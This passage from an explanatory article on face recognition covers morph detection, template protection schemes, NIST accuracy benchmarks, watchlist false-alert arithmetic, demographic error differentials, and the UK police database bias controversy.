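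Even so, a detector would be hard to use at a busy border. In May 2026, Ngan gave the example of a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. If 10,000 travellers pass through the gates in a day and one has a morphed passport, the detector will flag about 100 honest people and have a 72% chance of catching the morph. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

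Keeping morphs out of passports in the first place is simpler, and NIST considers it the most effective defence. If a passport office photographs applicants itself, they cannot submit a blend. But every country that admits a passport holder depends on the office that issued the passport, and Grother points out that some countries still accept photographs that applicants supply.

### Rebuilding a face from a stolen template

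A stolen template can be used to reconstruct a recognisable face, although companies sometimes imply that it is useless to a thief because people can't interpret its numbers. "Synthesizing Normalized Faces from Facial Identity Features" (2017) produced recognisable front-facing portraits from FaceNet templates. Someone who can run the same recognition software on a large collection of photographs can pair each photograph with its template, then train a second neural network to reconstruct faces from templates.

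Researchers measure the danger by testing whether a face recognition system accepts the rebuilt picture as a match. Mai, Cao and colleagues did this with FaceNet templates in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2018). At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, about 95% of their rebuilt faces matched the photograph that produced the template. About 58% matched a different photograph of the same person, which is closer to the test an impostor would have to pass. A rebuilt face would still have to pass any check for fakes, but a thief could also use it to search for the person in other photograph collections.

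Websites protect stored passwords by hashing them. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters that is very hard to reverse, and the website stores only that string. At each login, it hashes what the user types and checks that the two strings are identical. This doesn't work for faces, because two photographs of one person never produce exactly the same template, and the smallest change in a hash function's input gives a completely different output. An operator can encrypt templates instead, but an ordinary system has to decrypt them for each comparison, and a thief who obtains the key can read them all.

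### Cancelable templates

Researchers at IBM proposed another way to deal with leaked templates in 2001. The system scrambles a template with a secret transformation before storing it, then scrambles each new one the same way before comparing the two. If the stored version leaks, the operator chooses a new transformation and enrols the person again.

Here is an invented case with a template of only four numbers. At enrolment the software computes (0.7, −0.5, 0.1, 0.5), and at a later check it computes (0.7, −0.5, 0.5, 0.1) for the same person. Multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products gives a score of 0.84. The secret transformation puts the numbers in the order third, first, fourth, second, and reverses the signs of the first and last results:

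- stored at enrolment: (−0.1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5)
- computed at the later check: (−0.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.5)

The score is still 0.84, because both templates go through the same transformation. After a breach, the operator switches to another rule, which puts the values in the order second, fourth, first, third and then reverses the sign of the second result. The enrolled template becomes (−0.5, −0.5, 0.7, 0.1). It scores only 0.10 against the stolen version, so the stolen version no longer produces a match.

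Reordering numbers and changing their signs does not reduce accuracy, but a thief who steals the rule along with the template can reverse it and recover the original. To prevent that, the transformation has to destroy information. For example, a system could store only the signs, which are (−, +, +, +) in the first version. Nobody can work out the original numbers from those, but four signs allow only 16 different patterns, so many people would share one. Real templates have hundreds of numbers and lose proportionally less, but the system could still have used the discarded information to tell people apart.

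### Fuzzy commitment

Ari Juels and Martin Wattenberg proposed fuzzy commitment in 1999. Their method locks a random key with a biometric reading, and a later reading can release the key if it is close enough to the first. The method uses error-correcting codes from telecommunications. These codes add redundant data to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. In the simplest code, the sender transmits every bit three times and the receiver takes the majority value.

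Suppose the key is 101, and the software has converted the person's face into nine bits, 010 110 001. The symbol ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Enrolment works as follows:

1. The system repeats each bit of the key three times, which gives 111 000 111.
2. It combines this with the face: 111 000 111 ⊕ 010 110 001 = 101 110 110.
3. It stores 101 110 110 and a hash of the key, then deletes the key and the face bits.

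The next time the person appears, the light is different and two of the nine bits have changed, giving 011 110 101. The system combines this reading with the stored string:

101 110 110 ⊕ 011 110 101 = 110 000 011

The majority bits in the three groups are 1, 0 and 1, which gives 101. Its hash matches the stored one, so the system accepts the person. A stranger whose face gives 100 011 011 would produce 001 101 101. The majority vote then gives 011, whose hash does not match. To revoke the record, the operator picks a new random key and repeats the enrolment.

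The number of errors that the code can repair takes the place of the threshold. In this example, the code can repair one changed bit in each group, but two in the same group produce the wrong key. If each bit has a 10% chance of changing between readings, a group fails 2.8% of the time and the system rejects the right person about 8% of the time. With a 128-bit key, a common length in cryptography, the same code would reject the right person 97% of the time. Repeating each bit nine times lowers that to about 11%, but requires 1,152 bits from the face. More efficient codes exist, but they face the same trade-off.

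Irises suit the method better than faces because the usual iris template is already a string of bits. In *Combining Crypto with Biometrics Effectively* (2006), Hao, Anderson and Daugman used iris readings to recover a 140-bit key. Their system rejected the right person only 0.47% of the time in a test on 70 eyes. A face template consists of decimal numbers, and rounding them into bits loses some accuracy before error correction begins.

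The stored string also reveals information about the face. The face's nine bits have 512 possible values, but anyone who knows the code and sees the stored string 101 110 110 can narrow these to eight, one for each possible key. Practical systems use far longer strings, but a thief who holds a record can test as many photographs against it as they like. If the system has an FMR of 1 in 10,000, trying 10,000 strangers' faces gives a 63% chance that at least one releases the key, whether the key has three bits or 128.

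Temoshok and colleagues accept that template protection can make revocation comparable to cancelling a password, but revocation changes only the stored record. If somebody holds a convincing copy of the face up to the camera, the system will scramble it with the new transformation, or combine it with the new string, just as it would the owner's face. Template protection limits what a thief gains from a stolen database of templates, but attacks at the camera require the detectors described above.

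### When face databases leak

Template protection also does not help when the stolen files are photographs. In 2019, hackers broke into the network of Perceptics, a subcontractor of US Customs and Border Protection. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported the following year that the attack had compromised about 184,000 images of travellers from a face recognition trial, and that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web. Perceptics had copied the images to its own network without the agency's permission, so the agency's defences did not cover them.

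In the same year, researchers working with the website vpnMentor found an unprotected database belonging to BioStar 2, a building-entry system made by the South Korean company Suprema. They reported that it held 27.8 million records, including face recognition data, the fingerprints of more than a million people, and unencrypted passwords. Suprema later said that far fewer users were affected than press reports had suggested. It is unclear whether anyone copied the data before the company secured the database.

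## How often is face recognition wrong?

Face recognition also makes mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it. Its error rate depends on the photographs, the threshold and the number of people searched, so a single accuracy figure means little. Grother, Ngan and Watson, in *NIST Symposium*, list questions to ask a vendor who claims that "our algorithm is 99.5% accurate". If 99.5% is the share of searches that found the right person, the buyer needs to know how large the database was and how far down the list of results a match could be and still count as a success. If it is the share of genuine users the system accepted, the buyer needs to know how many impostors it accepted at the same threshold.

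### How NIST tests algorithms

The most widely quoted figures come from NIST, which tests software from developers worldwide for free. NIST (2020) describes its main test images as sequestered, meaning developers cannot use them for training or testing. A developer who had the images could tune a network to them, and it would then do better in the test than on other images. One smaller set came from the internet, so developers may have seen some of those images, but they do not know which ones NIST chose.

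In 2019, NIST reported testing face recognition searches on a main set of 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. It also used 3.2 million webcam pictures, 2.5 million press and amateur photographs and 200,000 side views.

The verification (1:1) test uses photographs from ordinary government work. The mugshots show American adults facing the camera in good light. Visa photographs are similar in quality, though some are scans of paper prints. Border officers take photographs with webcams, often in a hurry and against bright backgrounds, and the eyes in these are on average only 38 pixels apart. The worst pictures come from immigration kiosks, where a fixed camera sits above a touchscreen and nobody checks the pose. Most people look down at the screen, and the camera sometimes cuts off part of the face of a tall or short traveller.

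The table shows results as of 19 October 2026, taken from *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the vendors tested. NIST lists one algorithm for each of 451 developers. The median is the middle result among the algorithms tested on that type of image.

| Images compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
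| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, with heads turned at least 45° apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border and kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

When comparing two mugshots, the best algorithm wrongly rejects the right person about once in 500 attempts, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100,000. NIST's tests pair people only with strangers of the same sex, who are slightly harder to tell apart than random pairs. Kiosk photographs lead to one wrong rejection in 30 attempts, even though the travellers are cooperating and the threshold is no stricter than for mugshots.

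The choice of algorithm can matter as much as the choice of camera. On border photographs, the median developer's algorithm misses 17 times as many genuine matches as the best one. An algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th on the same photographs earlier in 2026, with a false non-match rate of 1.08%, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. A vendor can truthfully advertise that NIST has tested its product even if the product makes several times as many errors as the best one.

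Accuracy also depends on the age of the software. In 2017 an algorithm from the American company Rank One Computing wrongly rejected 28% of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in a million. Grother and colleagues report that the company had cut this to below 0.2% by 2023. They advise agencies to write contracts that let them replace their software regularly, because an agency that keeps an old version doesn't benefit from these improvements.

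### Searching 12 million mugshots

NIST's largest search test uses a gallery of 12 million people. The company NEC (2025) announced an error rate of 0.07% in that test, and in March NEC (2026) announced 0.06% in the latest search benchmark. In August, its competitor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said it had ranked first in all the mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people, but gave no error rate. The best current error rate is therefore probably 0.06% or slightly lower.

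That percentage is the miss rate, which depends on the threshold. When NEC reported its result in the same test in 2021, the threshold allowed a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%. If NIST still uses that setting, about six in every 10,000 searches for people in the gallery will miss them, and about 30 in every 10,000 searches for people not in the gallery will return a false match.

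Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* gives a fuller set of search results, from March 2023. The third column gives the share of searches in which the right person was enrolled but scored below the threshold. In the last column, a search is a miss whenever the right person did not rank first, regardless of the threshold.

| Probe and gallery images | Gallery | Best miss rate at an FPIR of 0.3% | Best miss rate without a threshold |
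|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot against mugshots | 12 million | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshot against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Webcam against mugshots | 1.6 million | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Side view against mugshots | 1.6 million | 5.89% | 5.17% |
| Border against border, at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million | 1.23% | 0.45% |
| Kiosk against visa | 1.6 million | 4.77% | 3.87% |

Searching with a side view instead of a frontal mugshot raised the lowest miss rate of any algorithm almost sixtyfold, while enlarging the gallery from 1.6 million to 12 million raised it by a fifth. Both changes raised the miss rates of less accurate algorithms more. Neurotechnology's algorithm, which ranked in the top 4% on mugshots, missed 0.26% of people in the smaller mugshot gallery and 0.65% in the larger one. It missed 24% with kiosk photographs.

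The threshold makes a large difference in the test with border photographs taken at least ten years apart. For many of the people missed at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3%, the correct photograph probably ranked first but scored below the threshold.

### What still goes wrong

In his June 2026 talk, "Face Recognition: A Solved Problem?", Grother says that a search will succeed 100% of the time under certain conditions. The operator must use a recent, leading algorithm, and the database must contain a photograph of the person that is not too old. Nobody must have manipulated the image. The picture must also fall within what engineers call the capture envelope, the range of poses, lighting and sharpness for which the software is meant to work. He also warns about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and differences between groups of people.

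In a standard portrait, the head may turn or nod by only about 5° and tilt sideways by about 8°. The best algorithms now work well outside these limits. Grother demonstrated this by putting a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with pictures of himself from other years. Ten algorithms ranked him first with a high score even when the search picture showed a full profile, a face in shadow or a head pitched 55° up or down. But most or all of them failed on a few pictures. One produced only a weak match, one got him to 15th place with a single algorithm, and another left him outside the first 50. Because these photographs are all of one man, they illustrate what is possible but do not give a success rate.

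The best algorithms can still recognise most people when a mask covers the lower half of the face. In March 2023, NIST added digital masks to border photographs and compared them with visa portraits. At a false match rate of one in a million, the best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.72% of pairs showing the same person, while the best result without masks was 0.15%. Because the masks were digital, the test did not include people whose real masks had slipped or covered more of the face.

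Ageing has also become a smaller problem for adults. The best verification algorithm is as accurate on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart as on mugshots in general. Teenagers' faces change much faster. NIST tested a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 on a gallery of 1.6 million people photographed as they entered the United States by air. When the gallery photo showed a young teenager and the search photo was taken ten years later, the algorithm failed to find 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males.

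An agency that relied on a ten-year-old photograph of a 13-year-old boy would fail to find him more than one time in five. Recognition was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and men were generally easier to recognise than women, except among teenagers. Grother adds that some algorithms do much better than others, so the Clearview figures do not show the limit for the whole industry.

He also names injury among the remaining causes of error. A recent photograph is the obvious remedy for both ageing and injury, but the person has to return to be photographed. Passport holders must do this eventually, but someone whose only photograph is an old mugshot may never do it.

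Identical twins cause the opposite error, because their photographs commonly score above a threshold set for an FMR of 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold enough to separate them would also reject many people whose own photographs differ a little. NIST published a separate report on the problem (2022) and now runs an ongoing test of it. Identical twins make up about 0.7% of the US population, and fraternal twins, who are no more alike genetically than other siblings, another 2.4%. If the photographs are good, people may tell identical twins apart better than software does, since they can look for a mole or scar that only one twin has.

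Face recognition can also confuse ordinary siblings, particularly in searches without a threshold. NIST researchers put a photograph of their colleague Mei Ngan into a gallery of 12 million mugshots and searched it with a picture of her sister. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. Her score was weak, so a strict threshold would have excluded her, but a detective using a fixed-length candidate list would have seen her at the top.

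### Why a tiny face can match the wrong person

A poor photograph can cause a miss because it looks less like the person it shows. Very small faces can also cause false matches. In one of Grother's examples, a picture of 32 by 24 pixels received a high score when compared with a picture of somebody else that was 142 pixels square.

A picture of 32 by 24 pixels contains 768 pixels, compared with 307,200 in one of 640 by 480. Software can enlarge it to the size the network expects, and the network will compute a template from it, but enlargement cannot restore the details that distinguish one face from another. Developers train networks mostly on faces large enough to recognise, so training does not push the templates of tiny faces apart. The scores are probably high because many of these templates are close together, since the pictures share the same blur whoever is in them.

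Turning the head can have a similar effect. Grother shows that both the FNMR and the FMR rise as faces turn away from the camera. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches between good frontal photographs mainly to real similarities of anatomy, which a better camera cannot remove.

An operator who sets the threshold using high-quality portraits may therefore get more false alarms than expected from a distant camera. Grother's remedy is to reject faces that are too small before they reach the network. The operator then has to accept that some people will pass the camera unchecked.

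### How a small error rate grows in a search

A search of a large gallery gives the software many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it compares a probe with one stranger. The chance of a false match is the FMR, so the chance of a correct rejection is 1 − FMR. If the gallery contains N strangers and the comparisons are independent, the chance that the software correctly rejects all of them is (1 − FMR)ᴺ. In every other case it returns at least one wrong person, which gives the formula introduced earlier:

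FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of 10,000 people, the result is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about one false alarm in every 100 searches for people who are not enrolled. With 12 million people in the gallery, the FPIR is 99.9994%. Nearly every such search would return somebody, and the average search would return 12 wrong people. The same software at the same threshold could be very reliable at a passport gate and useless for a national search.

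A gallery of 12 million needs a far stricter threshold, which is practical only if two photos of the same person score high enough to pass it. With good mugshots, the best algorithms give such pairs high enough scores, which is why enlarging the gallery reduced their accuracy so little in the 2023 results.

NIST warns that the formula does not apply to search algorithms that work in other ways. According to Grother, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of some of these algorithms stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. An operator cannot calculate these algorithms' error rate from a verification test and has to measure it in actual searches.

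Even when software does make N separate comparisons, they are only approximately independent. A badly blurred probe, or one of a person with a common type of face, may match several strangers while most probes match none. Because false matches cluster in this way, fewer searches produce one than the formula predicts. The FMR also differs between groups of people, so the result depends on who is in the gallery as well as how many.

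### When most people in a crowd are not on the list

Even a low FPIR can produce more false alerts than true ones if the system scans many people and few of them are on its watchlist. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the list. The system detects 90% of those ten and has an FPIR of 0.01%:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 10

A passer-by who is not on the list has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alert. But an alert has a 47% chance of being correct, because nine of the 19 alerts are true. Both figures describe the same system on the same day, so an operator can quote the first to reassure the public while a critic quotes the second.

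The second percentage changes greatly with the number of wanted people in the crowd, even if the software stays the same.

| People on the watchlist among 100,000 passers-by | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A high proportion of correct alerts in one place does not show that the system will do as well where there are fewer wanted people. The size of the watchlist also does not show how many of the people on it will walk past the camera. A longer list can make the results worse, because each added name is another chance of a false match, whether or not that person is in town.

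The example also assumes software much more accurate than an FMR of one in a million. If the watchlist held 10,000 people, an FPIR of 0.01% would require an FMR of about one in 100 million. With an FMR of one in a million, the camera would produce nearly 1,000 false alerts for the same nine true ones.

A higher FMR is workable with a smaller watchlist. In Grother's example, a casino checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats, with an FMR of one in a million. The FPIR is one in 2,000, which means about five false alerts a day. Casino staff can probably look into that many, but if only one of the 500 visits on an average day, most alerts will be about innocent customers. The system may also flag the same innocent people repeatedly, because a regular visitor who closely resembles someone on the list is likely to score highly against that person's photograph every time.

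### Do laboratory scores predict results in the field?

NIST tests face recognition on stored images, and people disagree about how much these tests show about a working system. Grother and colleagues say it is a misconception that the images are too good, a common criticism, and show webcam pictures from the southern US border that NIST searches against mugshots. The kiosk results are also evidence against this criticism, because they come from badly framed pictures like those a working system has to handle.

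Laboratory tests can also be larger. Grother and colleagues note that trials with volunteers in a mock-up of an airport or office can usually include only hundreds of people. Three hundred volunteers make 44,850 different pairs. At an FMR of one in a million, the expected number of false matches among those pairs is 0.04, so the trial would probably find none whether the true rate was one in a million or one in 100,000. NIST can also compare products fairly because it runs them all on the same photographs, whereas a vendor's own trial uses its own camera and volunteers.

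A test on stored images leaves out the camera and the people using it, which also affect how a working system performs. A gate that checks for a well-placed face before comparing it will wrongly reject fewer of the people it compares, and so have a lower FNMR, than a gate that accepts any picture. But it will also turn some travellers away before any comparison, and a stored-image test does not count those refusals. Nor does the test measure how well staff review the results, which can correct the software's mistakes or add new ones.

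Error rates differ most between photographs of people who pose and photographs of people who do not. The six image types in the current verification table all show people who knew they were being photographed. In March 2023, the table also included press-style photographs, with heads at any angle and some faces partly covered by hair or hands. The best algorithm wrongly rejected 2.93% of genuine pairs from that set, compared with 0.21% for mugshots at the same false match rate. NIST separately tests video of people who are not cooperating, and those results are a better guide to the accuracy of a street camera than the mugshot results.

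The laboratory figures are therefore most useful for predicting how well something like a passport gate will perform, where the pictures resemble NIST's and the operator can use the same threshold. They are much weaker evidence about a camera above a busy street. A police force considering such a camera needs to test it where it would be installed, at the threshold the force would use.

In a field trial, an operator can measure misses by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past the camera. False matches that let somebody in are harder to count because, as Grother and colleagues point out, the operator does not know who is an impostor and may never find out. For example, a man who gets through a border gate on his cousin's passport leaves the same record as an honest traveller.

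## Is it wrong more often for some groups?

NIST's headline error rates are averages over everyone in its photographs, but error rates vary with sex, age, race and region of birth. Researchers call these differences demographic differentials. The best-known study of the subject, *Gender Shades* by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a face as male or female, which is a different task from face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and graded each person's skin as darker or lighter. The programs gave the wrong sex for at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but for up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

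The results showed that companies were selling face software that worked far worse for some people than for others. The software was tested on sorting faces by sex, which is analysis rather than recognition, so the results could not show whether a passport gate or a police search had the same fault.

In a 2019 NIST study, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while missed match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. False matches were most common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women, the very old and the very young. The gap varied so much between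 algorithms that the report's advice, as Grother recalls it, was to "know your algorithm".

### Why misses and false matches have different causes

Misses depend heavily on the photograph. NIST gives the examples of a dark-skinned person photographed in poor light, a fair-skinned person photographed in too much light, and a very tall or very short person photographed from below or above because nobody adjusted the camera. Better lighting and an adjustable camera can reduce these differences between groups without changing the software.

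False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent, because the software tends to give two strangers from one group a higher score than two strangers from another, while the operator applies the same threshold to everybody. In the invented example below, the scores of pairs of strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, centred on 0.00 in group A and 0.05 in group B.

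| Threshold | FMR in group A | FMR in group B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 |
| 0.45 | 1 in 294,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 294,000 | 12 |

A small shift in the average score makes a large difference to the number of false matches because only the rare scores at the far end of each curve reach the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups but widens the ratio between them. Quoting only the ratio can therefore make the strictest setting look like the worst, even though members of group B are far less likely to be falsely matched there.

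The effect of a high FMR on a group depends on how the system is used. On phones, it makes a group member's device easier for a stranger of similar age and background to unlock. In a police search, it makes members of the group more likely to appear as possible suspects.

### Ratios and Gini coefficients

NIST publishes a table showing how the error rates of verification algorithms differ between demographic groups. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives an overall false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000. It measures the FMR separately for pairs of people who share a sex, age group and region of birth. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups.

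Grother's June 2026 talk gives three such rates, broken down by country, for an algorithm from March 2023 by the Slovak company Innovatrics:

- Polish men aged 20 to 35: 1 in 16,000
- Kenyan women aged 20 or under: 1 in 200
- Nigerian women over 65: 1 in 72

One of NIST's summary measures divides the worst group's rate by the best group's. For these three groups, the ratio is 16,000 ÷ 72, or about 222. It leaves out every group between the two extremes, and it is unreliable when the best group has almost no false matches, because one more or one fewer can change it greatly. Even the Polish men have roughly twice the overall rate, presumably because two people of the same sex, age and origin look more alike than most pairs.

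The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, takes all the groups into account. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, use the version in the international standard, which amounts to

G = average difference between two groups' FMRs ÷ (2 × average FMR)

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 if all groups have the same false match rate and 1 if all the false matches fall in one group. Per 100,000 comparisons, the Innovatrics algorithm made about 6 false matches in one group, 500 in another and 1,389 in a third. The average difference between two groups is 922 and the average rate is 632. G is the average difference divided by twice the average rate, so G = 922 ÷ 1,264 = 0.73. Grother picked these groups as striking examples, so 0.73 is not the algorithm's score across all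 50 groups. NIST describes its own version without doubling the average rate, so coefficients from different publications may not be comparable.

Neither measure reflects the overall number of errors. If an algorithm made ten times as many false matches in every group, its ratio and coefficient would not change.

The talk also describes a NIST test on a mixed population, which searched border photographs against visa photographs of men and women born in East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery returned somebody. At that setting, one algorithm had a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men, an 80-fold difference. At least one other algorithm had rates between roughly 1 in 2,000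 and 1 in 200 for all eight groups. Both algorithms had about the same rate for Eastern European women, so a buyer who looked only at that rate would not have seen the difference between them.

### The test of the UK's police database

British police forces share the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they search it by face around 25,000 times a month, using software from Cognitec. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test that software.

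For *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras. The gallery contained about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the gallery and 3,914 without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches.

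Large differences between groups appeared when the software used a threshold. The table gives the FPIR for each group, and its last row gives the share of enrolled volunteers the software found.

| Volunteers | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
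| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| **Enrolled volunteers found** | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery was about 100 times as likely to return a match as a search for a white woman who was not in it. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate probably comes from a single false positive, but the difference between white volunteers and the others is far too large to be chance. The false positive identification rate at this threshold also differed by age, from 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties to 0.1% for those over 41.

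At 0.90, the strictest setting, the software returned no false positives for anyone, which removed the difference between groups in that error. But it exposed a difference in misses. The software missed 13% of the Black volunteers who were in the gallery, 9% of the white ones and 2% of the Asian ones.

These percentages do not estimate how often the police get a false result. The real gallery is about 100 times larger, which normally means more false positives at the same threshold, and the photographs that police search with are often much worse. The people at risk also differ from those at a street camera. The laboratory points out that a false match in this kind of search directly affects somebody in the database, whom the police may then investigate, rather than the unknown person in the picture.

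### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 fewer would return a possible match.

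How much the police lost depends on how many of those results were correct, which cannot be worked out from the two percentages. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 eliminated over nine-tenths of the false positives and lowered the true match rate by only 1.6 percentage points. However, the test photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Blurred CCTV stills produce lower scores for the right person, so a stricter threshold probably loses more genuine suspects in practice than it did in the test. The forces' complaint may therefore have been partly justified, but a fall in the number of possible matches is weak evidence for it, because removing false matches would also reduce that number.

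The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the differences between groups were large. The department says the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". It relies on trained officers to review every result.

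According to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, the Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, and ministers heard of the bias that October. The final report arrived in April 2025, and the department published an updated version on 4 December. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known of the bias until about a week before then. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with both the Home Office and the police.

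Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were also using version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current. It quotes the company as saying that upgrades since then had greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which the laboratory has also tested. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". The department's published summary is more careful, and says that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation".

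The government also asked the police inspectorate, with help from the Forensic Science Regulator, to examine whether the bias had affected anyone. It reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the *Guardian*, says the inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

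### Scores as evidence in court

A differential can also distort evidence after the police have a suspect. Forensic laboratories increasingly report a comparison as a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of this score if the images show the same person ÷ probability of this score if they show different people

A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect is the person in the picture than if someone else is. To convert scores into LRs, a laboratory studies the scores of many pairs of pictures of people whose identities it knows. If strangers in the suspect's group tend to score higher than strangers in general, a conversion based on everybody will overstate the evidence against that suspect.

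In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested a commercial system used in forensic work and seven open-source ones on passport photographs, CCTV stills and video he made of 4,991 computer-generated people from 18 ancestry groups. On CCTV and video, the systems confused strangers two to three times as often as average if their faces were Afro-Caribbean, South Asian or Southeast Asian, and hardly ever if they were European. Using a single conversion to likelihood ratios for all groups overstated the ratio about twofold for the most affected groups and understated it for Europeans, with about a fivefold gap between the extremes. The newest system was the most accurate on stills but had the widest gap between groups on video.

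Generated faces can introduce their own bias. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African faces from one image generator as near-duplicates, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. Using a second generator halved the gap in likelihood ratios. He therefore repeated the tests on photographs of real people. The bias between Indian and white faces ran in the same direction, though its size varied between collections. With the commercial system, the false match rate for Indian faces was nearly nine times that for white faces.

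The groups hardly differed on the generated passport photographs, but Geradts's results on real faces support NIST's finding that false matches differ between groups even in excellent portraits. In one collection of good-quality celebrity photographs, the highest false match rate for any group was 6 to 19 times the lowest. The generated portraits may have been too easy to reveal such differences.

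### Language models that compare faces

General-purpose AI models that accept pictures can also judge whether two faces match. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, gave nine small open models pairs of photographs and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely each pair was to show the same person. They compared the models by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are the same. The best model, which its developers had trained specially on faces, had an equal error rate of 5.1% on a test that usually supplied many pictures of each person and 29.5% on one that supplied only a few. Two other models were close to guessing on the second test.

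The pattern of errors differed from that of ordinary face recognition. On the first test, white people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models that gave usable scores. Some of the worst models also looked fair because they were wrong about equally often for every group, so equal error rates are worth having only if they are also low. The study covers models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and does not show how the largest commercial models would perform.

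### Where the differences come from

Developers collect most of their training photographs from the web, where some groups are much more common than others. A network trained on few people from a group learns little about how to tell its members apart. Grother shows that some Chinese algorithms have a low false match rate on Chinese faces, while many other algorithms have a high one. The faces are the same in both cases, so anatomy alone cannot explain the high rates.

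Unbalanced training data does not fully explain the differences either. Linghu and colleagues trained networks on 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 people, divided equally among four ethnic groups, and the networks still performed differently across the groups. The researchers suggest that balancing the data mainly corrects a group's average score, but that false matches come from the few pairs of strangers who look most alike.

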